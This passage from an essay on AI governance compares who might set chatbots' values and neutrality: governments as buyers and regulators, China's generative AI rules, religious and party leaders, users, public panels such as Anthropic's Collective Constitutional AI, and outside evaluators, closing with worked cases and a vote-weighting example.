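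In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not to its speech. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, but the ruling may make it harder for a vendor that rejects a neutrality clause to argue that the government is punishing its opinions.

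### The state as a regulator

The American government has much less power over chatbots it does not buy. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hurley* that Massachusetts could not use its anti-discrimination law to make parade organisers include a group whose message they rejected. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites that case and a 2024 decision about social media to argue that the Constitution also protects the expressive choices of AI companies. On that view, no state could order a Catholic chatbot to give a secular account of marriage.

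Courts have not resolved the question. When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, and the parties later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) recounts. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems, arguing that it would make developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department took xAI's side, and a judge suspended penalties while the case continued, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The administration was thus opposing a state's standard for bias while writing its own into federal contracts. The two positions are legally compatible because the administration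 was setting its standard as a buyer, not as a regulator like Colorado.

Disclosure may be easier to require. A California law makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI has challenged this law too, but a judge declined to block it in March 2026, and xAI appealed, according to Lawfare. If the law survives, a state might be able to make a party disclose what its chatbot was trained on without dictating the chatbot's answers.

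American law also allows many falsehoods. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the government could not punish a man merely for lying about a military medal. So a political party could probably have its chatbot call an election stolen without breaking the law, unless the chatbot defamed someone. Fox News paid $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a claim that it had defamed Dominion, a maker of voting machines.

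China regulates what chatbots say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve values in 2012, and they include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or break up the country. They also forbid discrimination and false, harmful information. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

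A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how companies must test for compliance. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

The Associated Press wrote that Trump's order "mimics China's state-driven approach", in a story WCCB Charlotte published as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants*. Both governments try to shape a model's values, but an American company can turn down a government contract and still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that rejects the official values cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public.

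An elected government has a better claim than a company to set rules for everyone, and it can enforce them. But it is also the institution that chatbots most need to be able to criticise. Anyone who would let the present administration define neutrality should consider whether they would trust its opponents to do the same.

### Community leaders and users

A church's leaders can choose the documents for their own chatbot and endorse or disown one that somebody else built. They know the tradition, and most adult members accept their authority voluntarily, so they have a strong claim to decide how the chatbot presents doctrine, even though members often disagree with that doctrine. But their position gives them no special knowledge of geology or vote counting, and they have little claim to decide how the chatbot describes outsiders, who never accepted their authority.

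Users can choose another chatbot, change its settings or ask for a different point of view. They have to live with the advice, so they have a good claim to choose it. However, users cannot object to a slant they don't notice, and Sharma and colleagues' experiment suggests that people easily miss one that suits them. The effects can also reach other people, since a man who wrongly believes that someone stole an election may act on that belief.

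### Public panels

In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public write rules for a model, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own.

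Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Anthropic favoured statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles suitable for training. It left out two contradictory statements that had divided the groups, one putting the common good ahead of individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

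The public's finished list of rules overlapped by about half with the rules Anthropic had written for Claude. It placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set of rules using constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and then judges which of two answers follows them better.

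The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human judges found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine categories, including age, religion and disability. On a test of political opinions, the two models showed about the same lean, perhaps because Anthropic had set aside the statements on which people disagreed.

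The experiment has had a modest influence since, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which of the public's views to adopt. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the rules for Claude 3 in 2024, but its own staff wrote most of Claude's current constitution. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge sample answers and compared their views with its *Model Spec*. OpenAI then changed some rules but rejected other changes that participants favoured.

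A panel could have more power if a company promised in advance to follow its verdict. Its members aren't selling a product or running for office, so they have a better claim than most to decide what bias is acceptable. But a panel of Americans can't speak for Swedes, and a few hours of voting leaves little time to study hard questions. Panels are also poorly suited to settling questions of fact.

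### Outside evaluators

Journalists, academics and research institutes cannot change a chatbot themselves, but they can embarrass its maker. Schaul's test for the Washington Post led OpenAI to defend its model in public. Evaluators can also compare rival products and detect unequal treatment that a single user would never see. But their own choices affect the result, as the conflicting verdicts on Arya showed, and some, such as Gloo, have something to sell. Evaluators are better suited to checking whether a chatbot meets a standard than to setting one.

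### A divorce and a disputed election

Suppose a woman asks her Catholic parish's chatbot whether she may remarry after a divorce. The Church teaches that a valid, consummated marriage between two baptised people lasts until death, so she may not remarry in church unless a Church tribunal finds that her first marriage was never valid. Suppose also that a supporter of a political party asks the party's chatbot whether the other side stole the last election. The party's leaders say it did, but the courts found no evidence of theft.

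| Who decides | The parish's chatbot on remarriage | The party's chatbot on the election |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, under OpenAI's rules | The Church's answer, if the parish has asked for it | By default, the answer the evidence supports |
| US government as buyer | No say, because the chatbot is private | No say, because the chatbot is private |
| US government as regulator | Probably no power to change the answer | Can provide for defamation claims, but tolerates most other falsehoods |
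| Chinese regulators | An answer the state permits | An answer the state permits |
| Church or party leaders | Official teaching | The leaders' claim |
| User | Whichever view she asks for | Whichever view he asks for |
| Public panel | Perhaps the Church's view, labelled as such | Probably the evidence, if the panel sets general rules |
| Outside evaluator | Checks the answer against Church documents | Checks the answer against counts and court rulings |

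Most of the candidates would let the Church answer the first question, since the woman wants to know what her Church teaches and can go elsewhere for another opinion. They would disagree about what else the chatbot should tell her. A panel might want it to mention that other churches allow remarriage. Her bishop might not, and he has the stronger claim to decide how it answers a question about Catholic teaching. Neither may have the chatbot misstate the civil law on divorce, and leaving things out can be just as harmful. Church law allows a wife to separate from a violent husband, so if she is in danger and the chatbot tells her only that marriage is for life, it fails by the Church's own standard as well as other people's.

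The candidates disagree more deeply on the second question. All of them could accept a minimum standard that a chatbot must not invent facts or urge violence, but they may interpret it differently. A party that believes the election was stolen will agree that facts shouldn't be invented, but deny that its own claim is an invention. Governments may also stretch the ban on incitement beyond violence, as China does by including subversion of the socialist system.

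Letting election officials and courts settle the facts can fail, because sometimes they are part of the fraud. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, while the opposition released tally sheets showing that he had lost heavily. An opposition party's chatbot that called the election stolen would have had good evidence. A better minimum would require the chatbot to report the official result, the main court rulings and the evidence on each side, and not to claim more than the evidence supports. The party could still add that its leaders reject the result. An evaluator independent of both the party and the government could check such an answer.

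### Choosing the weights

Pooling everyone's preferences instead of picking one of these candidates moves the political question to "whose preferences define the shared target", as Törnberg and colleagues point out. Someone must still decide which groups to include, how to combine conflicting preferences and when to protect a minority from the majority.

Suppose a panel of 1,000 people considers a rule that every religious chatbot must also present views from outside its religion. The rule is supported by 70 percent of the 800 nonreligious members and 20 percent of the 200 religious members. Suppose also that religious people account for 90 percent of the use of such chatbots.

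| How the votes count | Support for the rule |
|---|---|
| Every person equally | 60% |
| The two groups equally | 45% |
| Each group by its share of use | 25% |

With the same opinions, the rule passes under the first method and fails under the other two. Counting people equally follows the usual principle of democracy. Counting groups equally protects a minority from outsiders who outnumber it, and counting by use gives the most say to the people the rule affects most. The panel cannot settle the choice by voting, because it would first have to decide how to count that vote. A company that trains on whatever ratings it receives is also choosing a weighting, one that gives the most say to the people who rate the most answers.
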